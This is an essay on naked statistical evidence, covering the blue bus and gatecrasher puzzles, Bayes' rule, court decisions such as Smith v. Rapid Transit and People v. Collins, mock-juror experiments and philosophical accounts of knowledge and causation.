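# Naked Statistical Evidence and the Ethics of Judging Individuals by Base Rates

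## What is naked statistical evidence?

Naked statistical evidence is evidence that shows only how common something is in a group a person or thing belongs to. It can make a claim about a person very probable without specifically linking them to the act in question. Lawyers and philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether a court may hold someone responsible on this evidence alone. The debate also applies outside court, because insurers, employers, police officers and acquaintances judge individuals by what is true of most people like them.

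The standard example is the blue bus. A bus injures a pedestrian at night and drives off, and nobody saw its colour. Of the 100 buses on the route, the Blue Bus Company runs 80 and the Red Bus Company runs 20. The pedestrian sues Blue. Both sides agree that the driver was negligent and that the injury is real, so they dispute only whose bus it was. The pedestrian's only evidence on that question is the size of the two fleets. The 80 percent is a base rate, the share of a group that has a given property. The group, here the buses on the route, is the reference class. There seems to be a 0.8 probability that the bus was Blue's, yet most people who consider the case feel that Blue should not have to pay.

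Legal scholars adapted the example from a Massachusetts lawsuit, Smith v. Rapid Transit (1945). They use different numbers, but the differences don't matter in principle. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, uses taxis instead of buses, and one company owns six in ten of them. The share is 70 percent in Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, and 75 percent in Ross (2020), *Recent work on the proof paradox*.

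According to Ross, a case rests purely on statistics when they are the only support for at least one of the claims that the accuser has to establish. Other claims in the same case can have ordinary case-specific evidence, meaning evidence linked, usually by cause and effect, to the particular act at a particular time and place. The injured pedestrian's testimony that a bus did the damage is evidence of this kind. Numerical evidence is not always naked. Thomson imagines a job applicant who alleges racial discrimination and brings figures showing that the employer's workforce looks quite unlike the local population. The figures point to a cause, the employer's intention to discriminate, which would also explain why this applicant was turned away.

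### Where the 0.8 comes from

Thomson spells out the step from the group to the single vehicle, and her reasoning also applies to the buses. The bus that hit the pedestrian was one of the buses on the route, and eighty out of a hundred of those were Blue's. Given those two facts alone, the probability that the bus was Blue's is 0.8. Adopting 0.8 as one's own degree of belief requires a further premise, that one knows nothing else relevant. If a Red driver confesses tomorrow, both facts will still be true, but nobody should still believe to degree 0.8 that the bus was Blue's.

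The reasoning also assumes that every bus was equally likely to be the one that crashed. A draft paper, *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference*, disputes this. Suppose the crash was a murder plotted by the chief executive of one of the two companies. The fleet sizes are then irrelevant, and the probability that Blue was responsible is 0.5, just as a library patron who owns 80 pens is no more likely to have scribbled in a book than one who owns 20. Or suppose exactly one company has a careless policy that gives each of its buses a 5 percent chance of crashing, and only one bus crashed. The probability that it was Blue then falls to about 0.16, because 80 buses under such a policy would probably have produced several crashes. The paper concludes that theories of legal proof should not rest on the blue bus example at all.

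That conclusion seems too strong. We can stipulate that the two companies' buses are equally prone to accidents, as most writers appear to intend, and the paper accepts that the probability is then 0.8. Still, the objection is a reason to be cautious about intuitions, because someone who refuses to find against Blue may doubt the number rather than the use of statistics.

### Gatecrashers and prisoners

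Two other examples have shaped the debate nearly as much. In *The Probable and the Provable*, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1977) described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a given spectator, A, paid at the gate or climbed over the fence. The organisers sue A for the price of admission, and since 501 of the 1,000 did not pay, the probability that A did not pay is 0.501. Cohen thought it manifestly unjust that A should lose when everyone agrees there is a 0.499 probability that he paid. He added that if the organisers can win against A, they can presumably win against every other spectator in the same position, and so collect 1,000 admissions while admitting that they had already received 499.

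The unease remains when the margin is much larger than one in a thousand, as in the legal scholar Charles Nesson's prisoner example. *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* (Shaviro, 1989) recounts a version in which 25 prisoners are in an enclosed yard and 24 of them together murder a guard. The other prisoner hides in a shed and takes no part, and nobody can tell which of the 25 he was. If a prosecutor charges any one of them, the probability of guilt is 24/25, or 0.96, and many people still would not convict. In *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences* (1979), Nesson argued that proof beyond reasonable doubt is incompatible with an unaided "leap from aggregate likelihood to a conclusion of guilt". Later authors often use 99 prisoners out of 100, and Ross points out that anyone who finds 99 percent too low can easily construct a case with a higher figure.

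Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, objects that both examples misdescribe what happens in court. A court starts from a specified act and asks whether the defendant did it. The 501 people who climbed the fence each did so at a different time, and the probability that A made any particular climb is 1 in 1,000, not 501 in 1,000. Likewise, if a prisoner is charged with dealing one particular knife wound, the probability that he did it is 1 in 100, not 99 in 100. The objection is stronger against the prison yard example than against the rodeo example. Cohen's organisers want their admission money, and for that it is arguably enough that A did not pay, whenever and however he got in. Schauer grants that his objection does not apply to the blue bus example, where the accident is fully specified and only the owner of the bus is unknown.

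### Equal probability, different verdicts

These cases are a puzzle, and not just hard, because of how courts describe the standard of proof, which is how strong a case must be for a verdict. In most civil suits the claimant has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence in the United States and the balance of probabilities in many Commonwealth countries. In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Legal probabilism is the view that courts should weigh evidence by probability theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes it as a minority view among legal scholars. Its adherents usually treat both standards as probability thresholds. On this view, a civil claim needs a probability above 0.5, and Ross puts the criminal threshold somewhere above 0.9.

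Shaviro gives an example of how one might arrive at such a figure. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is nineteen times as regrettable as acquitting a guilty one. At a probability of guilt of 0.95, the expected regret from convicting (0.05 × 19) equals the expected regret from acquitting (0.95 × 1), so a court should convict only above that point. If the two errors are equally bad, as people commonly assume for civil suits, the same calculation gives 0.5. Judges disagree about the criminal figure. In a survey that Thomson cites, almost a third translated "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability of 1, while more than two thirds gave 0.95 or less. The prisoner's 0.96 is enough by the standard of that larger group, and Blue's 0.8 is well above the civil threshold.

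In a different version of the bus case, Blue and Red run 50 buses each, so before any testimony the bus is equally likely to belong to either company. A witness then testifies that the bus she saw was blue. Tests show that she names the colour of a bus correctly 80 percent of the time, whichever colour it is. The probability that the bus was Blue's is again 0.8, and a court could well find Blue liable on her testimony.

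Enoch and colleagues emphasize how similar the two cases are. In the original case, the bus is one of the buses on the route, 80 percent of which are Blue's. In the new case, it is one of the buses that this witness calls blue, and 80 percent of those are also Blue's. A verdict against Blue would be wrong one time in five on either kind of evidence. The puzzle is that the standard of proof appears to require only a probability, and both bodies of evidence give the claim the same probability, yet courts will normally find for the pedestrian on the testimony and not on the statistic. In *When probability is not enough*, an essay for Oxford University Press, the philosopher Martin Smith raises Blue's share to 90 percent and supposes that the witness is less reliable than that. Courts would still accept the witness and reject the statistic, although the statistic leaves less room for error.

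Either the two kinds of evidence differ in some way that the probabilities do not capture, or the reluctance is a mistake. Shaviro calls the reluctance squeamishness. According to Schauer, the great bulk of the literature tries to justify it.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The two fleets had to be equal in the witness case for the comparison to come out even, and Bayes' rule explains why. The rule is simplest in terms of odds: a probability of 0.8 for a claim and 0.2 against it makes odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds are the odds before a piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence itself. It is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Then:

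posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The witness says "blue" 80 percent of the time when the bus is blue and 20 percent of the time when it is red, so her testimony has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. With 50 buses of each color, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so the posterior odds that the bus was blue are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. In the original case, the fleet sizes alone give odds of 4 to 1, and there is no further evidence about this bus. For a strict legal probabilist, only the final odds matter, not whether they came from the base rate or the testimony.

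The rule also shows that courts cannot avoid base rates just by insisting on witnesses. The mathematics magazine Plus gives the example of a town with 85 blue taxis and 15 green ones, and a witness who is right 80 percent of the time. If she reports a blue taxi, there is a 96 percent chance that it was blue. If she reports a green one, the chance that it was green is only 41 percent, because her mistakes about the many blue taxis outnumber her correct reports of the few green ones. People who answer "80 percent" in both cases commit the base rate fallacy by leaving out the prior odds.

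It is also hard to know which base rate to use, because every individual belongs to many reference classes. Blue might run 80 percent of the buses on the route, 30 percent of those that run after midnight, and all of those with worn brakes. Enoch and colleagues set this problem aside because it arises for witnesses too. A witness's 80 percent accuracy is also a rate over some set of sightings, and the night of the accident may have been darker than most of them. The problem is different for minds that can be copied exactly, such as digital emulations of a brain, because the reference class for one copy can consist of others that started from the same state. The group's record is then close to a record of the individual's own dispositions to act in certain ways, and objections that depend on hidden differences between the members become much weaker.

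### Past acts, future acts and opinions

Courts use a base rate to decide whether someone did a past act. Cohen's spectator has already either paid or climbed the fence, and a verdict against him holds him responsible for climbing it. Courts also have few verdicts to choose from. Frederick Schauer's draft chapter *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) observes that a statistician could easily resolve both civil cases by collecting 51 cents on a one-dollar ticket from each of the 1,000 spectators and making Blue pay 80 percent of the damages. Courts almost always award everything or nothing instead.

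Using base rates to predict a future act differs from using them to judge a past one. Suppose the rodeo organisers wonder whether to post a guard near the same spectator next year. The figure of 0.501 describes last year's crowd, so a forecast needs the extra assumption that people who climbed the fence once tend to do it again. A forecast also need not accuse anyone of having done wrong, which may be part of why people accept base rates more readily here. Insurers set premiums for teenage male drivers by the record of that group, and some towns restrict pit bulls although, as Schauer notes, probably most pit bulls are not dangerous. But a forecast can harm a person as much as a verdict does, for instance when a judge decides whether a prisoner is too dangerous to release.

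Statistical evidence can also shape the opinion one person forms of another. An acquaintance who hears about the rodeo may come to think of A as a cheat, without suing him or guarding against him. Ross points out that an individual can believe that someone is probably guilty and act on that hedged belief, while a court has to treat the person as guilty or absolve him. Even so, Smith thinks the puzzle persists outside the courtroom. He argues that someone who knows only Blue's share of the buses would be jumping to conclusions in believing outright that the bus was Blue's, whereas someone who had heard a witness say so could justifiably believe it. Enoch and colleagues similarly distinguish acting from believing. In their view, a delicatessen's questionable record is reason enough to avoid its sandwiches, even if it does not justify the corresponding beliefs.

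In practice the uses overlap. A parent who thinks a babysitting applicant is probably reliable still has to decide whether to hire them. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* lists many such choices outside the law, from tax audits to customs inspections, in which someone who is 80 percent confident must still either act or not.

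## How do courts and jurors treat it?

Most writers on the blue bus example assume that a real court would reject the pedestrian's claim. That assumption comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), a Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decision that takes up no more than three pages of the law reports. The facts of the case differ from those of the textbook example.

### Smith v. Rapid Transit

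At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, a woman was driving east along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when a bus came towards her at about forty miles an hour and forced her to the right, into a parked car. She described the bus as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued the Rapid Transit company, which conceded that if the bus was one of its own, a jury could decide whether the driver had been careless. The only question on appeal was whether she had enough evidence that the bus was the company's.

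Rapid Transit held the sole franchise for a bus line on Main Street. Another line ran in Winthrop, but not on that street, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court noted that the company conceded its route included the scene of the accident. The plaintiff also had the timetable, which showed buses leaving Winthrop Highlands, the district she was driving towards, at 12:10, 12:45, 1:15 and 2:15. The trip took thirty minutes, so if the 12:45 was on time, it was still on its route at one o'clock, heading the same way as the bus she met.

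The trial judge directed a verdict for Rapid Transit, meaning he thought no reasonable jury could find against it, and the higher court agreed. The company's franchise did not keep private or chartered buses off Main Street, so the bus could have belonged to someone else. The judges wrote that, at most, "perhaps the mathematical chances somewhat favor" the claim that the bus was Rapid Transit's, and they held that this was not enough.

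They relied on their court's earlier decision in Sargent v. Massachusetts Accident Co., which gives two examples. A court may not find that an undescribed car made this year is coloured just because coloured cars made this year outnumber black ones. Nor may it find that a particular man did not die of cancer just because only a minority of men do. According to Sargent, a claim is proved when the evidence produces "actual belief in its truth" in the minds of those deciding, even if some doubts linger.

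The plaintiff offered no count of buses and no percentage, and there was no Red Bus Company. Nobody knew how many chartered buses used Main Street at night. The reference class was also uncertain, because it consists of buses and anything else that looks like one, as Allen and Smiciklas (2022) point out in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*. Her case was weaker than the pedestrian's in these respects, but the timetable made it stronger in another. It put a particular bus near the right place at about the right time, which a company's share of the buses cannot do.

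The decision could therefore mean only that she had not shown the chance to be clearly above a half. The cancer example is harder to explain that way. The court knew that most men do not die of cancer, but it still would not allow the inference that a particular man did not, which looks like a rule against naked statistics. But the test of actual belief sets no minimum size for the majority, and someone who learned that Blue ran 999 of the 1,000 buses might well come to believe that the bus was Blue's.

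### People v. Collins

Scholars often compare Smith with a criminal case, *People v. Collins*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1968. In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She saw a young woman with blondish hair running away. A neighbour, John Bass, saw a white woman with a dark blonde ponytail leave the alley and get into a yellow car driven by a black man with a beard and a mustache. The police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, who roughly fitted the description and drove a yellow Lincoln with an off-white top. Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen Malcolm. Bass identified Malcolm at trial but had been unsure at an earlier line-up, when Malcolm had no beard.

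To strengthen the identification, the prosecutor called a college mathematics instructor, who explained that the probability of several independent events all occurring is the product of their separate probabilities (the product rule). The prosecutor supplied the probabilities himself. He suggested 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car, 1 in 4 for a man with a mustache, 1 in 10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1 in 3 for a woman with blonde hair, 1 in 10 for a black man with a beard and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. Their product is 1 in 12 million. He told the jury that these estimates were conservative and that the real figure was "something like one in a billion". The jury convicted both defendants of robbery. Malcolm appealed, and the court reversed his conviction with one judge dissenting.

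The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of the six numbers and had not shown that the characteristics were independent. Some plainly were not, since most men with beards probably also have mustaches. But the judges thought the reasoning would have failed even if the numbers had been perfect. The figure of 1 in 12 million was the chance that a random couple would fit the description, but the prosecutor invited the jury to treat it as the chance that the Collinses were innocent.

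An appendix to the opinion uses the figure to calculate the chance that a second couple also fit the description. If 12 million couples might have been in the area, and each had a 1 in 12 million chance of fitting, the probability that at least one fit is about 0.63 and the probability that exactly one fit is about 0.37. That leaves about 0.26 for two or more. Since the witnesses saw one such couple, at least one exists, and the probability of a second is 0.26 divided by 0.63, or a little over 40 percent.

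Some later accounts mistake this 40 percent for the probability that the Collinses were innocent. Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of that probability. On the prosecutor's numbers, the couple's appearance was 12 million times more probable if they were guilty than if they were innocent. If they were otherwise no more suspect than any of the 12 million couples, their prior odds of guilt were about 1 to 12 million. The posterior odds are then about even, so the match alone would make their guilt about 50 percent probable. Bass's identification would raise that probability, and their alibi would lower it.

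The court also had a worry that better statistics would not remove. Bass might have been mistaken, or the driver might have worn a false beard. The judges thought nobody could put a number on such possibilities, and that a jury given a number for everything else would probably neglect them.

Collins is weak authority for a ban on naked statistics, because the prosecution also had eyewitnesses and some suspicious conduct (Malcolm ran from the back door when the police came), and its statistics were invented. The judges saw "no inherent incompatibility" between law and mathematics, but they also said, more broadly, that Malcolm should not have had his guilt "determined by the odds". The Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe went further in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). He concluded that even if mathematical methods made trials much more accurate, they would conflict too sharply with other values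 for courts to use them generally.

### Civil claims that went further

The Michigan Court of Appeals considered statistical evidence of ownership in *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp* (1979). A sheet of ice slid off a passing truck and broke the windshield of the Kaminskys' Volkswagen, and Joyce Kaminsky lost an eye. Witnesses could say only that the truck was yellow and carried the Hertz logo. Both sides agreed that Hertz owned about 90 percent of such trucks. The rest belonged to licensees or franchisees, or were trucks Hertz had sold without repainting. The trial judge gave judgment for Hertz without a trial because he thought any verdict against it would be guesswork. The appeals court reversed his decision and sent the case back.

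The judges mentioned the 90 percent but relied more on the logo. They reasoned that a company that sends out trucks under its name has a duty to the public to answer for them, and that its records can show who had the truck that day, while the injured person may have no way to find out. They therefore presumed that Hertz owned or controlled the truck unless it produced contrary evidence. The burden of proof stayed with the Kaminskys, and a jury still had to decide.

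So the court did not hold Hertz liable on a statistic, and the statistic was not naked either, because the truck that did the damage carried the logo. The 90 percent is a share of the trucks that carry the logo, not of all the trucks on the highway, so the evidence is closer to a witness's testimony that the bus was blue. In addition, Michigan law required heavy vehicles to display the owner's name, and a couple who followed the truck for two miles saw no name except Hertz.

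Guenther v. Armstrong Rubber Co. (1969) often comes up in the same discussions, although it decided a narrower question. A tyre exploded while a Sears mechanic was mounting it. Lexplug's case summary, *Guenther v. Armstrong Rubber Co*, reports that he remembered a 15-inch tyre with black walls, but the one his manager recovered, which the defendant admitted making, was 13 inches with white walls. The trial judge held the mechanic to his own testimony and directed a verdict against him. The federal appeals court reversed, because an injured man can honestly misremember a tyre and a jury should resolve the conflict. Judge McLaughlin, who wrote the opinion, called this the only question on appeal. Allen and Smiciklas compare the case to Smith, because among the later decisions that cite it they found only one, unreported, that suggests any resistance to probability.

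Courts rely on group frequencies most openly in claims about disease. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Enid Costello's daughter sued the company that had employed her mother at a steel drum factory. Mrs Costello worked mostly in an office but breathed some asbestos dust as she moved around the factory, and she died of mesothelioma, a cancer almost always caused by asbestos. Like everyone else, she had also breathed asbestos from the general atmosphere. The trial judge found that the factory had raised her risk from 24 to 28.39 cases per million, an increase of 18 percent.

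He dismissed the claim under a test that lawyers call "doubles the risk". If an exposure multiplies the risk of a disease by R, and the extra cases add to those that would have occurred anyway, then a fraction (R − 1)/R of the exposed people who fall ill do so because of the exposure. When R is 2, the fraction is one half. For Mrs Costello it is 4.39/28.39, or about 0.15, far below the civil threshold.

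Her daughter still won. The Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge, and UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* reports that seven Supreme Court justices unanimously upheld the reversal. They applied a special rule that the House of Lords created in 2002 for workers with several negligent employers. It makes anyone who wrongfully and materially increased the risk of mesothelioma liable for the disease, because medical science cannot tell whose dust caused it. The company had argued that the rule should not apply to a single employer, since statistics could establish causation in such a case. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, the court answered that data linking exposure to incidence are not a satisfactory basis for liability while the exact origin of the disease remains unknown.

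The justices thus refused to decide the case on a statistic, which here favoured the defendant. Their decision does not mean that English courts reject such evidence in general. Lord Phillips, the court's president, saw no reason in principle why the test could not apply to other diseases with two competing causes. But he called a relative risk of just over 2 a "tenuous basis" for finding the actual biological cause, partly because the margin is so small and partly because the underlying studies may be unreliable. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Ltd*, Lord Mance accepted that courts may use epidemiological evidence cautiously and alongside evidence about the particular people involved.

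American judges have used the same threshold. Lord Phillips discusses a 1997 decision in which the Supreme Court of Texas found a rational basis for linking a doubled risk to the civil standard of proof, though it would not treat a relative risk of 2 as a litmus test. When a court does find for a claimant on such evidence, its position is close to that of Cohen's rodeo organisers. If an exposure triples the risk, two thirds of the exposed patients are ill because of it, but nobody can say which ones.

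### Convictions on a DNA match

Criminal courts also convict people when a DNA match is the only evidence of who committed the crime. Allen and Smiciklas cite decisions from Tennessee, Texas, Wyoming and other states, and a 2017 judgment in which the Irish Supreme Court upheld such a conviction. Some courts changed gradually. In 2001 the Arkansas Supreme Court was careful to say that DNA was enough when combined with other evidence, but by 2006 it described DNA "alone" as sufficient to identify an attacker. Some other countries still require additional evidence.

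These convictions depend on arithmetic like that in Collins, but with measured frequencies instead of invented ones. Suppose the profile from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and one unrelated person in a billion would match by chance. If laboratory error is negligible, the likelihood ratio is about a billion. If 50 million people could have committed the crime and nothing else points to the defendant, his prior odds of guilt are about 1 to 50 million. The posterior odds are then 20 to 1, or a probability of roughly 0.95. This is slightly lower than the prisoner's 0.96, on which many people would not convict.

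Most philosophers would deny that a DNA match is naked statistical evidence. The culprit left the sample at the scene, and the one in a billion figure is the rate at which innocent people would match, not the rate of guilt in some group to which the defendant belongs. Allen and Smiciklas think the distinction is pointless. They argue that everyone agrees somebody left the DNA, and that the disputed step of linking it to the defendant depends entirely on how common the profile is in the population. They are right that this step is statistical, but the two kinds of statistic play different roles. In Bayes' rule, fleet sizes set the prior odds, while a match changes them. A legal system could consistently accept verdicts that rest on match statistics and refuse those that rest only on base rates such as fleet sizes.

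Even when a match is certain, it may prove little if it has an innocent explanation. In State v. Pastuer (2010), a man had a drop of his murdered former partner's blood on his shoe, but the two had lived together for a long time and nobody could say how the blood got there. The court found the evidence insufficient.

### Is there a rule against naked statistics?

Allen and Smiciklas believe that the whole literature starts from a false premise. They write that US law has no general aversion to statistical proof, and that even naked statistics can support a verdict if they are reliable. They regard *Smith* as an insignificant case about poor evidence, and they reject as baseless the philosopher Martin Smith's claim that the plaintiff should have won under prevailing legal doctrine.

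By their account, later courts rarely used these decisions to support the supposed rule. Courts in other states have cited Collins 79 times, almost always to say that data need a sound foundation and that lawyers must present them carefully. In 1988 the Massachusetts court that had decided Smith explained that courts reluctant to admit statistics had mostly faced speculative or misleading ones. In 2014 it upheld a conviction based on fingerprint evidence while acknowledging that such evidence is "necessarily probabilistic".

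Fingerprints, like DNA, are traces of a particular act, so their use in court does not settle whether courts accept base rates. Mail fraud and heroin cases are better evidence. Federal mail fraud requires proof that the defendant's scheme used the mail, and several appeals courts have let prosecutors prove this by showing that an office customarily mailed such documents. One court affirmed a conviction even though the witness conceded that the office might not have followed its practice every time. In Turner v. United States (1970), the vast majority of heroin in the country was imported, and the Supreme Court let a jury infer from this that the defendant's heroin had been smuggled. That inference, which supported a criminal conviction, has the same form as the one from the fleets to the bus.

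These cases show that American courts sometimes rest a finding on a base rate, but not that they would do so on the question at issue in the blue bus hypothetical, which is whether this defendant committed the act at all. In Turner, the base rate concerned where the heroin came from, and other evidence showed that the defendant had it. The office custom likewise proved how a document travelled, not who the swindler was. Judges may accept statistics more readily on secondary elements of an offence than on identity. Smith, where identity was the only issue, fits that pattern.

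Allen and Smiciklas reply that they searched for decisions expressing a general objection to probability and found none. This is some evidence that courts have no such objection, but the search covers only disputes that produced written opinions, and a lawyer whose only evidence is the defendant's share of the traffic may never file the case. They also dismiss the blue bus case as one of the "weird hypotheticals" that demand impossible knowledge. That may be good advice for judges, but it does not answer the philosophers' question of what a court should do if it had a reliable figure of 80 percent and no other evidence.

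Other legal scholars do see a rule. In *Cognitive Science and the Sufficiency of "Sufficiency of the Evidence" Tests*, Callen describes an earlier round of the debate, in which Shaviro argued that a general rule prohibits verdicts on "entirely" statistical evidence and that the rule rests on misconceptions. Callen and Allen answered that the category of "entirely" statistical evidence makes no sense. Shaviro's rule is too broad to fit the cases. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that American courts have seldom, if ever, identified a wrongdoer by a base rate alone. Sargent gives one explicit reason for refusing to do so.

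Courts can also accept numbers too easily. Meyerson and Meyerson, in *Significant Statistics*, criticise paternity cases in which judges assume, before considering the DNA test, that a man has a 50 percent chance of being the father, whatever the other evidence. Under that assumption, a test result with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises the probability to 99 percent. If he was initially one of 100 equally likely men, the same result raises it to about 50 percent.

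### What mock jurors do

The psychologist Gary Wells tested ordinary people's reactions in *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992). In his version of the blue bus case, a woman sees a bus kill her dog but cannot tell which company owned it. Some participants learned that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80 percent of the traffic on the road and the Grey Bus Company for 20 percent. Others read about a weigh-station attendant who had recorded a Blue bus on the road at the relevant time and a second witness who testified that such records were wrong 20 percent of the time.

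Wells asked for two answers, the probability that a Blue bus killed the dog and a verdict. The average probability was about 80 percent in both groups. The verdicts were far apart:

| Evidence | Average probability that it was a Blue bus | Verdicts against Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | about 80% | 8.2% |
| Attendant's record | about 80% | 67.1% |

Psychologists call this gap the Wells effect. No single probability threshold can produce it, because 80 percent would either meet the threshold in both groups or miss it in both. The result also bears on the suspicion, raised by the indifference argument against the blue bus, that people who refuse to find against Blue simply doubt the number, since Wells's participants reported the number and still refused. But they may have repeated the figure from the materials without fully accepting it, which is hard to tell because they were asked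 for a probability right after being given one.

The effect is more surprising in two further versions. In one, an official testified that tyre tracks at the scene matched 80 percent of Blue's buses and 20 percent of Grey's. In the other, he testified that he believed a Blue bus was responsible, based on a technique that is right 80 percent of the time. Participants again put the probability at about 80 percent in both versions, but they tended to find against Blue only when the official stated his belief.

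The tracks, unlike the traffic shares, are a physical result of the accident. On most definitions they are case-specific evidence, and they have a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as the witness's testimony about the colour of the bus. If jurors reject them too, their reluctance cannot be due only to base rates or missing causal links.

Wells proposed that people reason from the fact back to the evidence, asking whether the evidence would be wrong if the verdict were. If the bus was Grey, the attendant's record and the official's belief were wrong, but the traffic shares and the matching percentages are still correct. On this theory, jurors disregard evidence whose truth does not depend on who was responsible. The theory fits all four versions but is hard to reconcile with convictions based on DNA. An expert's testimony that a profile matches, and that one person in a billion shares it, would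 also remain true if the defendant were innocent. Perhaps the effect fades when the numbers become extreme, but the four versions cannot show this because they all used 80 percent.

Keith Niedermeier, Norbert Kerr and Lawrence Messé offered a rival explanation in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (1999). They suspected that people side with the Blue Bus Company when they can easily imagine a Grey bus causing the accident. They reproduced the Wells effect, then altered the version in which the official believes that a Blue bus was responsible. In the new version, he admitted under cross-examination that a Grey bus could have caused the accident. Participants also rated how easily they could picture this. They found against Blue less often when a Grey bus was easier to picture, although their estimate of the probability that a Blue bus was responsible stayed the same.

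The official's admission adds nothing to the evidence, because anyone who knows that his technique errs one time in five already knows that the bus might have been Grey. If a redundant reminder can change verdicts, part of the common reaction to the blue bus may come from how vividly people imagine an error, which is no reason to let a defendant off. That is a problem for philosophers who treat the reaction as a sign of a deep principle of proof. But a juror who can easily picture an innocent defendant may still be responding, clumsily, to the fact that the evidence fits innocence just as well as guilt.

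Hal Arkes, Brittany Shoots-Reinhard and Ryan Mayes looked for other influences in *Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making* (2012). They added a witness whom cross-examination showed to be unreliable. Her testimony affected the verdicts but not the estimated probabilities, though it should have affected neither. In contrast, evidence that the Grey company was not responsible affected both. Participants mistakenly lowered their estimates of the probability that a Blue bus had killed the dog, and they returned fewer verdicts against Blue.

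In three experiments, the same researchers asked participants whether it is unfair to blame the Blue Bus Company when the evidence shows only that it probably hit the dog. Those who agreed were much more likely to find for Blue in every version of the case. Many people therefore seem to hold a moral view about verdicts as well as a view about probabilities. The legal scholar David Wasserman had suggested something similar two decades earlier, when he argued that statistical verdicts deny the defendant's autonomy. But the correlation does not show that the moral view led to the verdicts, since participants may have endorsed the statement to justify a verdict they had already reached. Even if the moral view is sincere, it still needs a defence, because the attendant's record also shows only that Blue probably hit the dog, and two thirds of Wells's participants were willing to hold Blue liable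 on that evidence.

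## Does a bare statistic fall short of knowledge?

The mock jurors in Wells's study gave Blue the same 80 percent probability on both kinds of evidence, yet most would hold the company liable only on the attendant's record. Many philosophers think these jurors noticed a real difference between the two kinds of evidence. They think testimony, unlike fleet sizes, can give a court knowledge or at least meet some condition for knowledge, though they disagree about which condition.

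### The lottery ticket

The usual starting example is a fair lottery with a million tickets. Suppose someone holds one ticket, and the draw has taken place, but she has heard nothing about the result. She can be almost certain that she has lost, and could sensibly bet on it at long odds, but most people would say that she does not know it. Now suppose the lottery has only a thousand tickets, and the newspaper prints a winning number that is not hers. Newspapers make mistakes, so Enoch and colleagues stipulate that the chance that she won after all is again one in a million. This time most people would say that she knows she has lost. Knowledge must therefore require something more than high probability.

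Raising the probability does not turn a bare statistic into knowledge. Thomson imagines that Alfred knows only that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, so the probability that Bert will lose is 0.95. Alfred tells him, "I know you are going to lose", and advises him to throw the tickets away. If Bert does so and then learns that Alfred was relying only on the odds, he has a complaint, and it is equally good whether the tickets lost or won. The same would be true if he held five tickets in a million.

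The bus that hit the pedestrian is like a ticket drawn from 100, of which 80 are Blue's, and the witness is like the newspaper. But the intuition about lotteries has an awkward consequence, which Martin Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018) takes from the philosopher John Hawthorne. Someone who believes she will not be able to afford a safari next year is committed to believing she will not win a large lottery prize before then. If the odds alone cannot justify the second belief, it is hard to see how she can be justified in the first, and the same problem arises for many ordinary beliefs about the future.

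### A causal connection

According to Thomson, people feel that such cases lack evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. That connection can take several forms. If a witness reports a blue bus, the bus's being blue would explain why it looked blue to her. If Blue had given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain why one of its buses crashed. If a Blue bus hit a parked car a few streets further on and its driver was plainly drunk, his drunkenness would explain both accidents. The size of Blue's fleet has no such connection with the crash, since it does not explain why the bus was a Blue one on this occasion, and the crash does not explain the fleet's size.

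Thomson thinks the connection matters because without it a true verdict is just luck. A jury that tosses a coin and convicts a man who happens to be guilty has treated him unjustly, even though he deserves the penalty. She extends this to juries that convict on good odds. Tice and Simonson, acting independently, both shoot at Summers, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five, and a single pellet kills him. The probability that the pellet was Tice's is 0.95. But she argues that if the jury convicts Tice of murder on that ground, a correct verdict would still be luck. To remove the luck, the jury needs what she calls a guarantee, a fact whose causal link to the crime ensures that the defendant did it.

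Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015), offers a counterexample to the causal account. Hannah is the first person to climb the fence at a rodeo. People in the ticket queue see her and follow, until 700 of the 1,000 spectators have got in without paying. The organisers pick Hannah at random and sue her on the head count alone. Her act helped cause the statistic, so it is causally connected to her guilt, but the case against her seems no better than the case against any other spectator. He also objects that if the bus was really red, its being blue cannot have caused the testimony that it was blue. The account then seems to condemn every mistaken verdict, even when the court did nothing wrong.

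Both objections are stronger against the formula that Blome-Tillmann attributes to Thomson than against what Thomson wrote. She requires a civil jury to find it more likely than not that the facts before it guarantee the defendant's liability, and a criminal jury to be sure of this beyond reasonable doubt. The facts need not actually guarantee liability, and a careful jury can be wrong about whether they do. A jury that has never heard how the gatecrashing began has no reason to think that Hannah started it.

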